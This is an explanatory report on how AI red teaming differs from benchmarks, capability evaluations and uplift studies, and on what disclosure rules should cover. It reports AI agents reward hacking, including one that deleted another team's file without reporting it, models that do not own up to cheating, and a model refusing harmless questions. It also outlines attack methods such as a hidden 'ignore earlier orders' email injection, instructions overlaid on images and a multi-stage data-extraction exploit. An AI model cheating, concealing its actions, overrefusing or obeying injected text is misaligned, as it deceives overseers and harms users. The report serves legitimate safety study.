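# What counts as AI red teaming, and which other ways of finding flaws disclosure rules should cover

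## What a flaw is, and how AI developers look for flaws

Red teaming tests a plan, an organisation or a machine by having people play its enemy. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed the practice from computer security. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, red teaming has become the best-known way of looking for flaws in large language models, the programs behind such chatbots. These programs learn to write by training on very large amounts of text. Developers also test their models on fixed sets of questions, inspect the data the models learn from, read records of what the models did, and ask outsiders to audit them.

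The difference matters when a government wants to know what developers have found. A rule that requires developers to report "red-team results" may miss a serious flaw found another way, such as by an engineer who noticed it in a log file. A rule that covered flaws however they were found would catch more of them, but developers would have more to report and officials more to read.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

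People who work on AI, computer security and product safety use different, overlapping terms for things that go wrong. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which designs a shared system for reporting problems with AI products, defines four of these terms. It defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to breach a policy on an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. The policy may be explicit, like a company's published rule that its model must not help anyone build a weapon, or implicit, like a reasonable expectation that nobody wrote down. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that fits the implicit kind, in which Hofmann and colleagues found that language models assigned speakers of African-American English less prestigious jobs than speakers of Standard American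 English. This bias can appear without anyone attacking the model, and the people it affects may never learn of it.

"Vulnerability" and "hazard" both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but different professions use them. Security specialists say "vulnerability", usually for a weakness that somebody could exploit on purpose. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the example of NGINX, a popular program for serving web pages. In 2021 it had a defect that let an attacker take complete control of the machine by changing one or a few bytes of network traffic. Safety engineers say "hazard", which doesn't require an attacker. For example, car-braking software that misjudges slick roads is a hazard even before anyone has crashed, because rain alone can trigger the error.

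An incident is an event that has already caused harm or loss, or broken a policy. Spring and Bawa recall the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, whose software sometimes carried out operations in the wrong order. Engineers find this type of error hard to reproduce and hard to trace to particular lines of code. Several patients died in the mid-1980s. Their deaths were incidents, but the software error was a flaw before it hurt anybody.

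Longpre and colleagues call "flaw" the broadest category because it covers problems whether or not a malicious person is involved and whether or not harm has occurred yet. Read literally, their definitions make "flaw" only slightly broader than "hazard", since they count a breach of policy alone as an incident. In practice, "flaw" is much broader. Few security teams would log the dialect bias as a vulnerability, and few safety engineers would call it a hazard, but both could agree that it is a flaw. The drawback of this breadth is that the definition depends on "policy", and people can dispute what an unwritten policy requires. Users may disagree, for example, about whether a model that declines to discuss an election is faulty or prudent.

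### The stages of development and the checks at each

A developer begins by collecting data such as web pages, books, computer code and pictures. At this stage, staff look for flaws mostly by inspecting the data. They can search it for private information, illegal images and pages that someone may have planted to mislead the model, and they can remove copies of the questions they plan to test the model on later. But they cannot read it all. In its *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that a dataset may be too large to review or partly unavailable, and that its examples can interact in ways that are hard to reason about.

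Next, during training, computers adjust the model's numerical settings, often many billions of them, until it predicts the next piece of text well. Engineers review the training code, watch the error rate for sudden jumps, and save copies of the partly trained model at intervals so that they can run short tests on them. These tests can reveal a skill that appeared earlier than expected or a bug that has spoiled part of the run. They reveal less about the eventual product, because the model only continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant.

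That behaviour comes from fine-tuning, a further round of training in which the model learns from sample answers, human ratings or automatic scores on tasks. Developers compare successive versions of the model on fixed sets of questions. Red teamers often start at this stage too, because the model now has refusals they can try to get past. Fine-tuning can also introduce flaws. For example, a model scored on whether its code passes a set of tests may learn to fool the tests instead of writing working software. Reading the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the model did, can expose this and involves no attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, describes on the *CAISI Research Blog* how models cheat in evaluations where they carry out tasks on their own, and the AI tools it built to analyse the transcripts.

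Before release, developers may let their own staff use the model, both in conversation and as an agent that writes code or runs commands. In real work, staff use the model in situations that no test writer thought of. Complaints from colleagues, crash reports and automatic monitoring of the agent's actions can all reveal flaws. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) suggests also giving a small group of outside users controlled access, as in a beta test of ordinary software. Because beta testing is more open-ended than red teaming, it can show red teamers how people actually behave.

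After general release, a system has far more users than any test team has members. Developers then learn of flaws from user reports, outside researchers, journalists and incident investigations. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when customers use a system in ways nobody considered during development. According to NIST, the difficulty arises because developers understand the model deeply but seldom see what resellers and end users do with it, while end users know the setting but lack the technical insight.

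A new version, safety filter or connected tool such as web search can bring back an old flaw or create another, so engineers rerun their earlier tests after an update and compare the results. This is called regression testing. Findings also become outdated. NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound, and CSET describes a red-team exercise as capturing the model's state at one moment.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teams should work throughout the life of an AI system, which they divide into seven stages from inception to retirement. At inception, they want a red team to question whether the problem needs AI at all. They complain that many AI companies test only what they have already built. If they are right, what a developer learns from its data and training runs comes mostly from people outside the red team, and a rule about red-team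 results would not cover it.

### How the term "red team" came to AI

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the Prussian army adopted it in 1812, using blue pieces for Prussia's own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran military simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

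*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counts as red teams not only groups that play the enemy but also devil's advocates, who criticise an organisation's assumptions, and outside figures who offer judgement independent of its normal procedures. All of them deliberately challenge the plans of the organisation that set them up, though the board conceded that the boundary with other management tools "is not a sharp one". An organisation can still ignore a weakness that an exercise exposes. One of the board's examples is the Japanese navy's rehearsal in May 1942 for the battle of Midway, where the presiding admiral set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. Someone asked what the carrier force would do if enemy carriers appeared on its flank and got a vague reply.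 Nobody prepared for that event, and it happened in the battle.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it formed red teams to assess the security of classified systems. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes a later, larger exercise in which an NSA team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. The team broke into Defense Department networks with off-the-shelf equipment and seriously degraded military command and control. The shock led the department to create its first joint cyber command in December 1998.

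As the security trade grew, it gave different names to tests of different scope. The narrowest is a vulnerability scan, in which software checks for known weaknesses but, according to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), does not exploit them. A penetration test exploits the weaknesses to see how far an attacker could get. The *penetration testing* entry in NIST's security glossary describes assessors trying to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. A red-team exercise targets the whole organisation. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attack, under real-world conditions, on an organisation's missions or business processes, and CIS includes policies and procedures as well as technical defences.

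At a bank, a penetration tester might spend two weeks on the online-banking site and show that a badly built form exposes account numbers. A red team might phone the help desk, talk someone into resetting a password, use that password to enter the payment system, and record how long the security staff take to notice. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets a standard for using threat intelligence to guide red-team tests on live production systems.

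AI companies adopted the term "red teaming" but changed what is tested. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise held up to that time. In such an exercise, according to CSET, testers might be told what the model is not supposed to do, then try one prompting strategy after another until it does it. Most of these exercises examine a single model in isolation. Their scope is therefore often closer to that of the penetration tester at the bank than to that of the red team there, because they don't involve a help desk, payment system or security staff.

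The term "red teaming" brought with it the older idea of an enemy. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, observe that the field still tends to picture a threat as a malicious person or an unexpected query. They argue that this often draws attention away from harms that arise in everyday use, such as a model's treatment of a dialect. Red teamers can find unequal treatment if they set out to look for it, but a team whose instructions list only forbidden outputs has little reason to do so.

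### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Engineers call the full set of checks testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Spring and Bawa write that software makers have relied on TEVV for more than four decades, and they classify AI red teaming as one part of it.

NIST's outline uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term for any documented way of determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, with a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification and validation are evaluations with a particular goal. Suppose a hospital orders a model that summarises patients' notes. To verify the model, the supplier checks it against the written order, which requires each summary to list every allergy and run to at most 200 words. To validate it, the hospital finds out whether it serves the doctors on the ward, who may also need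 the dates of past operations, which the order didn't mention. A test might run the model on 1,000 old notes and count the missing allergies. The model could pass both that test and verification but still leave out the dates, a flaw that only validation would reveal.

Experts disagree somewhat about how well these methods carry over to AI. Spring and Bawa think AI requires some adaptation but not a drastically different approach. They argue that ordinary software has always posed safety risks and had to cope with unexpected inputs, and that it is less predictable than people suppose. They cite Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. NIST uses the same framework but focuses on the obstacles. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets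 its specification, is not generally achievable for large models. Many AI systems are also hard to test by taking them apart and checking the pieces, as engineers often do with complicated systems. Results will often show tendencies or likelihoods, not definite measures. The two positions are compatible, because the same kinds of check can apply to AI even if passing them justifies less confidence when the system is a large model.

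The vocabulary is not yet settled. In August, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals, and asked the public to comment on the definitions of "test", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation". "Red teaming" is even less settled. In its outline, NIST warns that some common uses of the term in AI conflict with other uses in AI and in other fields. The official US definition, in NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry, is broad enough to include tests that involve no attack.

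## What makes a test a red-team exercise

Since 2018 Microsoft has had a team that attacks the company's own AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Some of these products were models on their own, and others were finished applications, such as assistants that use a model to summarise a user's email. The paper describes the stages of an exercise, from the first plan to the repair.

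### From threat model to repair

A red-team exercise starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm through the system, how, and with what result. Microsoft's has five parts: the system, the actor whom the testers imitate, the techniques, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. In the case of the email assistant, the actor is a scammer who sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore earlier orders and display a malicious link. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish text they should summarise from commands they should follow. If the user clicks the link, the impact may be stolen data or malware on the user's computer.

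Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing the impact first and working backwards to the routes an attacker could take, because this ties the findings to harms that could really happen. They also leave out attacks that require abilities the model lacks. For example, if a small model cannot read Base64, a way of encoding text as letters, digits and symbols, testing whether it obeys instructions written in Base64 would waste time.

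Next, the organiser chooses the testers. Microsoft uses its own staff and brings in specialists where needed. Other organisers recruit outside experts, hire crowdworkers (people who do short online tasks for pay) or set one language model to attack another. The choice of testers affects which flaws they find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes exercises in which crowdworkers and conference visitors had little time and typically tried for harms that were easy to produce. Harms that take longer to produce may have gone untested.

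Testers also need access to the model, and most get the same access as a customer, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers. Some experts receive a version without safety guardrails to see what the model would do if someone got past them. A few methods require the model's internal numbers to calculate which change to the input would push the output furthest in the wanted direction. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work as well as these calculations, or better, and a real attacker would not have that access to most commercial systems.

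The rules of engagement set out how long testers have, what they may access and what they must not do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Instructions for people often list forbidden actions, while those for AI attackers often state that no ethical constraints apply.

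Testers then use what they learn from each attempt to plan the next. One Microsoft operation tested a model that accepts a picture along with text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal. After trying various techniques, the testers laid the malicious instructions over the picture as text, and the model often complied. Another operation had three stages. Testers first used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to discover the system's internal functions. They needed that information for the second stage, in which they planted an instruction that made the system write a script calling those functions. Finally, they ran the script to extract private user data.

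Testers record the steps so that others can reproduce the failure. Reproducing a failure is harder with AI than with most software, because the same prompt can produce different answers, and a single successful attack doesn't show how likely the failure is. Microsoft built a tool called PyRIT that sends many prompts and variations of them, partly to estimate that likelihood.

A person or a model also has to judge whether each answer counts as a failure. Microsoft uses a second language model for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but relies on human experts for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts gives the attack success rate. Testers often use this rate to compare systems, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider the evidence for such comparisons too weak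 in many cases.

Finally, the testers hand their findings to the people who can fix the system. At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the repairs. In one video-processing application, the testers found an outdated component that let a specially made video file reach internal resources. The product team updated the component and cut it off from the network. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), however, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, and found in *Organization Matters* that the same people often both looked for weaknesses and proposed repairs. In traditional security exercises, a separate "blue team" of defenders handles the repairs.

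### Two readings of the US definition

The US government defined AI red teaming in an executive order of October 2023. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, repeated the definition almost word for word in a proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). It describes AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", in which testers often work with the developers under controlled conditions. It adds that the testing is "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams' that adopt adversarial methods" to look for problems such as discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse.

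On a wide reading, the first sentence is the whole definition and the second only describes what happens "most often", so a test without adversaries can still qualify. Suppose the supplier of the hospital model described earlier runs it on 1,000 old notes and counts the missing allergies. On the wide reading, this is red teaming because it is a structured effort to find flaws. A planned comparison of how the model treats two dialects would also count.

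On a narrow reading, the second sentence clarifies the first. Adversarial methods are then the core of red teaming, and the words "most often" allow for minor departures, such as a team that has another name or works part-time. Attempts to get past a model's refusals would qualify, but the allergy count and the dialect comparison would not.

The text better supports the wide reading, because only the first sentence uses the word "means", and several of the examples in the second, such as limitations and discriminatory outputs, can be found without an attack. But the context favours the narrow reading. If every organised search for flaws were red teaming, the term would add nothing to "testing". The Bureau's explanation of its proposal also lists the results of reliability tests separately from those of red-team testing, which would be odd if red-team testing already included most reliability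 tests. A developer deciding what to report under the rule's red-team clause could have defended either reading.

Even the wide reading excludes some ways of finding flaws. An engineer who happens to notice a flaw in a log file has not carried out a "structured testing effort". A hobbyist who spends an evening talking a chatbot out of its refusals probably hasn't either, although the hobbyist behaves much more like an adversary than the supplier who counts allergies. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues criticised the definition on other grounds, because it doesn't specify which risks red teaming can deal with, who besides the developer should take part, or how testers should document what they find.

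### Rival definitions

In their post for CISA, Spring and Bawa treat AI red teaming as part of TEVV and define it as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". This definition requires the evaluator to be an outsider but doesn't require an attack. Taken literally, it excludes everything Microsoft's team does and includes an outside laboratory's scoring of a model on a fixed list of safety questions. By "third-party", Spring and Bawa seem to mean people outside the company rather than a separate team within it, since they describe the wider family of AI checks as external testing too.

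The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on guidance from more than 100 experts. Its glossary describes red teaming as a systematic search by "dedicated individuals or teams" for a system's weaknesses, limits and potential misuses, carried out "through various methods". The definition does not require an outsider or an adversary. Leaving out an adversary may be deliberate, because the same glossary mentions simulated attacks when it defines penetration testing.

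Another glossary, in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), is much stricter. It defines red teaming as a structured adversarial exercise in which human testers or automated agents try to elicit harmful, unsafe or policy-violating behaviour. It calls the method dynamic, unlike benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed inputs. Red-team findings describe how badly a system can behave but don't show what a typical user would experience.

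Microsoft's usage falls between these. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that red teaming emulates real-world attacks on whole systems, and one of their eight lessons is that it is not safety benchmarking. Yet the actor in their threat model may be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, rather than an attacker, and the team has played people in distress to see how a chatbot responds.

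The table applies these definitions to three tests, all of them planned and all meant to find flaws.

| Definition | Developer's own team tries to get past the model's refusals | Outside firm scores the model on a fixed list of medical safety questions | Developer's own team poses as a user in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US definition, wide reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US definition, narrow reading | Yes | No | Doubtful |
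| Spring and Bawa (CISA) | No | Yes | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues (Microsoft) | Yes | No | Yes |

Most people in AI would call the first test red teaming, and only CISA's definition excludes it. Independence still matters because, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues point out, conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending something as drastic as blocking a release. They add that external teams may be more willing to recommend it but often lack the power to make it happen. Independence therefore affects how far to trust the results. It is a poor way to decide whether a test is red teaming, since an employee and a contractor who send the same prompts for the same purpose are doing the same thing.

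It is harder to say whether red teaming needs an adversary. Majumdar and colleagues object to treating it as "strictly an adversarial exercise" whose purpose is to collect clever ways of breaking a system. They want a collaborative inquiry into what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in the real world. The devil's advocates of military red teaming are a good precedent for this approach, but it also covers much of ordinary risk management. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes a public form of red teaming, infers from existing practice that the main objective is coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of the harms a system could cause. A team that aims for coverage will spread its effort differently from one looking for the worst failure.

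Practitioners also disagree. In the interviews by Ren and colleagues, testers at outsourcing firms described their job as simulating malicious hackers. Employees of technology companies more often described it as evaluating how systems respond and how people react, and one stressed that the point was not simply to attack or steal information.

### What varies under the same name

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues showed how much red-teaming practice varied by early 2024. They examined six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its model Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. Some organisers ran a single round, while others used the first results to decide where to look next. Some had a specific concern, such as national security, but most gave testers a broad goal like finding "harmful" behaviour. Crowdworkers and conference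 visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two exercises ran for six or seven months before release.

Disclosure varied just as much. Organisers of three of the six exercises published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and in one case they released the full set of 38,961 attacks. Organisers held back the details when the model was already public or the subject was national security. None published the complete cost. No exercise led to a decision not to release the model. The survey gives a reason to keep red teaming despite these inconsistencies, because all six exercises exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

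The research literature was no more uniform. Of 104 papers in the survey, 20 relied on people trying prompts by hand, and 42 added AI to that process, for instance to write the prompts. Another 14 used algorithms that repeatedly altered a prompt until the system failed, and 28 attacked a particular part of the system, such as its training data or its handling of rare languages. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues concluded that red teaming was useful as a "big-tent idea", but that offering it as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

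Even when two organisers agree on the method, their instructions can differ enough to change the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) identified thirteen ways instructions vary, including length, examples, definitions of harm and how narrowly they specify the risk. They then ran an experiment with AI programs as the red team, using instructions from five real exercises with human testers. They rewrote each set of instructions for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only that category, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed added instructions for making a particular poison.

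This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names only the broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
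| Names a narrower category | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without explicit definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The averages for level of detail hide larger differences. On the most heavily guarded target, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but those aimed at the specific poison succeeded only 5.3% of the time, probably because naming it triggered the model's refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best. Overall, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack. If a team reports few failures, the model may therefore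 be robust or the instructions may have been unhelpful, and readers cannot tell which without seeing the instructions.

The experiment gives better evidence about the kind of harm and the level of detail, which the researchers deliberately varied, than about the examples and definitions, which came with the five original texts. Some other feature of those texts could explain the differences. The attackers were also programs, and people may respond to instructions differently. But the main patterns recurred when a stronger commercial model replaced the attacker, and again when it served as the target.

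### Working criteria and hard cases

A test can be classed as a red-team exercise if it meets three criteria. First, the tester acts as an adversary who wants the system to do what it should not. Second, the tester uses the system's response to one attempt to shape the next. Third, the tester tries to cause a failure and counts a breach as a success, whereas someone measuring performance would only record a score. The tester may be an employee or an outsider, a person or a program.

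Under these criteria, some of the Microsoft team's own work is not red teaming. Its testers posed as distressed users in long conversations and looked for harmful replies, but nobody played an adversary. Their test for gender bias in an image generator was closer to measurement. They wrote prompts, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Falling outside red teaming doesn't make either test less important. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does. Dropping the first criterion would bring the distressed-user test back in, but it would also count a software tester who clicks around a program looking for bugs as a red teamer.

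Automated attack generators can meet all three criteria. Feffer, Qian and colleagues used PAIR, in which one model writes a prompt, receives the target's answer and revises the prompt in response. The adversary's stance comes from the instructions, which commonly give the attacking model a role and a goal. Adaptation made a difference in their experiment; the researchers added PAIR because the attacker's first prompts failed when sent unchanged. A script that only encodes a list of prompts in Base64 and sends each one once does not adapt, however many it sends.

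Testing a model with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get past its safeguards, fails the second criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues use "red teaming" for jailbreaking in general, while Feffer, Qian and colleagues left static jailbreak templates out of their review. The people who first devised the prompts were probably red teaming. An engineer who replays them on a new version of the model is running a benchmark or a regression test. If the engineer notices that the role-play prompts work best and starts writing new ones, the exercise becomes red teaming. A person's job title doesn't determine whether their work is red teaming. One red teamer interviewed by Ren and colleagues worked in a group of four who each monitored an assigned list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it.

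Domain experts who explore a model without a plan of attack are harder to classify. A chemist with early access might ask questions to find out what the model knows and follow up on interesting answers. The search is adaptive, but the chemist has no adversary in mind and would be as satisfied with a good answer as with a bad one. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that some early efforts called red teaming were open-ended experiments of this kind, meant to understand what a model could do. The chemist starts red teaming when they act as a poisoner and try to get a usable recipe past the model's refusals. An expert can switch between the two within one conversation, so others can tell which parts were red teaming only from the instructions and the transcript.

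In a public bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws but does not prescribe how they find them. The same flaw can be reported by someone who tried one jailbreak after another until one worked, which meets all three criteria, and by someone who got a dangerous answer to an innocent question, which meets none. Both reports arrive through the same form, so a company that wanted to count its red-team results would have to ask each person how they found the flaw.

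## Benchmarks, capability evaluations and human studies, and what their results prove

Many tests of AI systems involve no adversary. The most familiar is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers run in the same way on every model. A person or a program marks the model's replies against answers settled in advance, and the score is usually the share that are right. A benchmark can reveal flaws that its designers foresaw and could turn into questions, such as wrong drug doses or worse answers in one dialect than in another. It is less likely to reveal a flaw that nobody thought of, because the questions stay the same whatever the model does.

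A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, including things its developer would prefer it couldn't do. The tasks may come from a benchmark, but testers also try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They may give it more time to reason, tools such as a command line, several attempts at each task, or extra training on similar tasks. Without elicitation, a low score could mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers set it up badly. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes cybersecurity tests of this kind at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which a model has to find a hidden "flag" while staying within the task's limits.

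A high score on such a test indicates a flaw only if the ability lets someone breach a policy. Skill at breaking into computers may be welcome in a product for security firms but alarming in a free chatbot. The testers want the model to succeed at the task, so they have no reason to trick it unless it refuses. If it refuses and they rewrite their prompts until it complies, they have started red teaming by the criteria above.

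An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model helps people do a task. Suppose researchers recruit 200 students without laboratory experience and randomly assign them to two groups of 100. One group may use the internet and an AI model, the other only the internet. Examiners who don't know which group each student was in mark the students' plans for a difficult but harmless procedure. If 40 students with the model produce a workable plan, against 25 without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Such a study can show that a model gives beginners real help with something dangerous, even if none of its answers looks alarming alone. The students only have to attempt the task, and nobody has to attack the model.

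Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the model rather than to, say, keener students choosing to use it. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several ways to lose this advantage. Students in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, groups may share what they learn, or the company may update the model halfway through. The guidelines also set a strict statistical threshold of 0.005, or 0.5%, for new causal claims. The imaginary study would not meet it, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time if the model made no difference. Roughly 155 students per group would be enough if the percentages stayed the same.

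The results of even a sound study apply only to the people, task and model version it tested. The word "uplift" is also confusing because organizations use it differently. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. AISI uses it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, uses it for changes between versions of a model.

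Inconclusive results can still affect a release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Humanity's First Exam

Benchmarks for leading models usually contain hard questions, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy ones. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether models answer such questions correctly every time. In one question, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

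The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in a family share the same logic but differ in details such as names or the layout of a picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools, and another model marked the answers. The researchers used these marks to calculate the chance that a model would be right on a single try, and the chance that it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times.

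| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try, but by 29.4 points when an answer had to be right on all six tries. Averaged over the models, about half of the questions that a model failed under this stricter measure were ones it got wrong every time. It got the rest right on some tries and wrong on others, so a tester who tried each question once could easily have missed those failures. Visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

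The scores also depend on elicitation. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered every question correctly in 8.0% of families when it had no time to reason, and in 44.7% at a high reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5.5 refused some questions, though they were harmless, and counting those refusals as failures lowered its score by 4.4 points. An evaluator measuring what the model can do, rather than how it behaves as a product, might have excluded the refusals.

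The researchers chose the questions in a partly adversarial way, though nobody attacked the 18 models. They started from social-media posts about elementary AI mistakes and wrote new questions to test the same abilities. They kept a question only if at least one model on a small panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. This comes close to red teaming the panel, although the researchers weren't imitating anyone hostile. They then gave a fixed list of questions to the models in the ranking, nearly all of which came out after the questions were written.

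A model that fails a fifth of these families won't necessarily fail a fifth of everyday requests, because the researchers had discarded the questions that every panel model got right each time. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models.

### Cheating by AI agents

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a benchmark for cheating on ordinary tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that an agent satisfies the check on a task without doing the task as intended. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space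 in a file store shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, and Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. These rates are imprecise, and the true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be as low as 1.2% or as high as 7.8%. The difference between the top and bottom of the list is therefore reliable, but the order of the best few may not be. Gray Swan funds the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to some AI developers.

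The test has no attacker, since the imagined user wants honest work and the agent takes the shortcut unprompted. But the designers have to leave a shortcut within reach, so the results show how often agents cheat when they can, and different shortcuts could give different rates.

Someone also has to recognise the cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) considers human inspection and marking by another model unreliable. He instead builds shortcuts into an existing set of command-line tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Asking the agent afterwards works poorly. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time.

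AISI found such cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which measure capability. It defines cheating as taking any shortcut that is outside the task or against the rules. The Next Web reports that, in 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and definitions differ, but they do show that a capability test can expose other kinds of flaws. Unnoticed cheating would also have made the capability scores wrong. Forkast reports that the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before.

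### Searching and sampling

Red teamers look where they expect failures, and one reproducible breach is enough to show that a failure exists. But their results can't show how common failures are, just as tax inspectors who examine only suspicious returns can't work out how many taxpayers cheat. For that, the inspectors would need to pick returns at random. Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to using red teaming to show that a failure exists, which they call an "existence proof", but they criticize the percentages that people calculate from such searches.

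In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 red teamers made 5.7 million attempts to break through models' defences, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 of the participants ever succeeded, and a different mix of skilled and unskilled people would have produced a different percentage for the same models. The contest proved that the models can fail, but the 2.8% doesn't measure how often they would fail for ordinary users or for a determined criminal.

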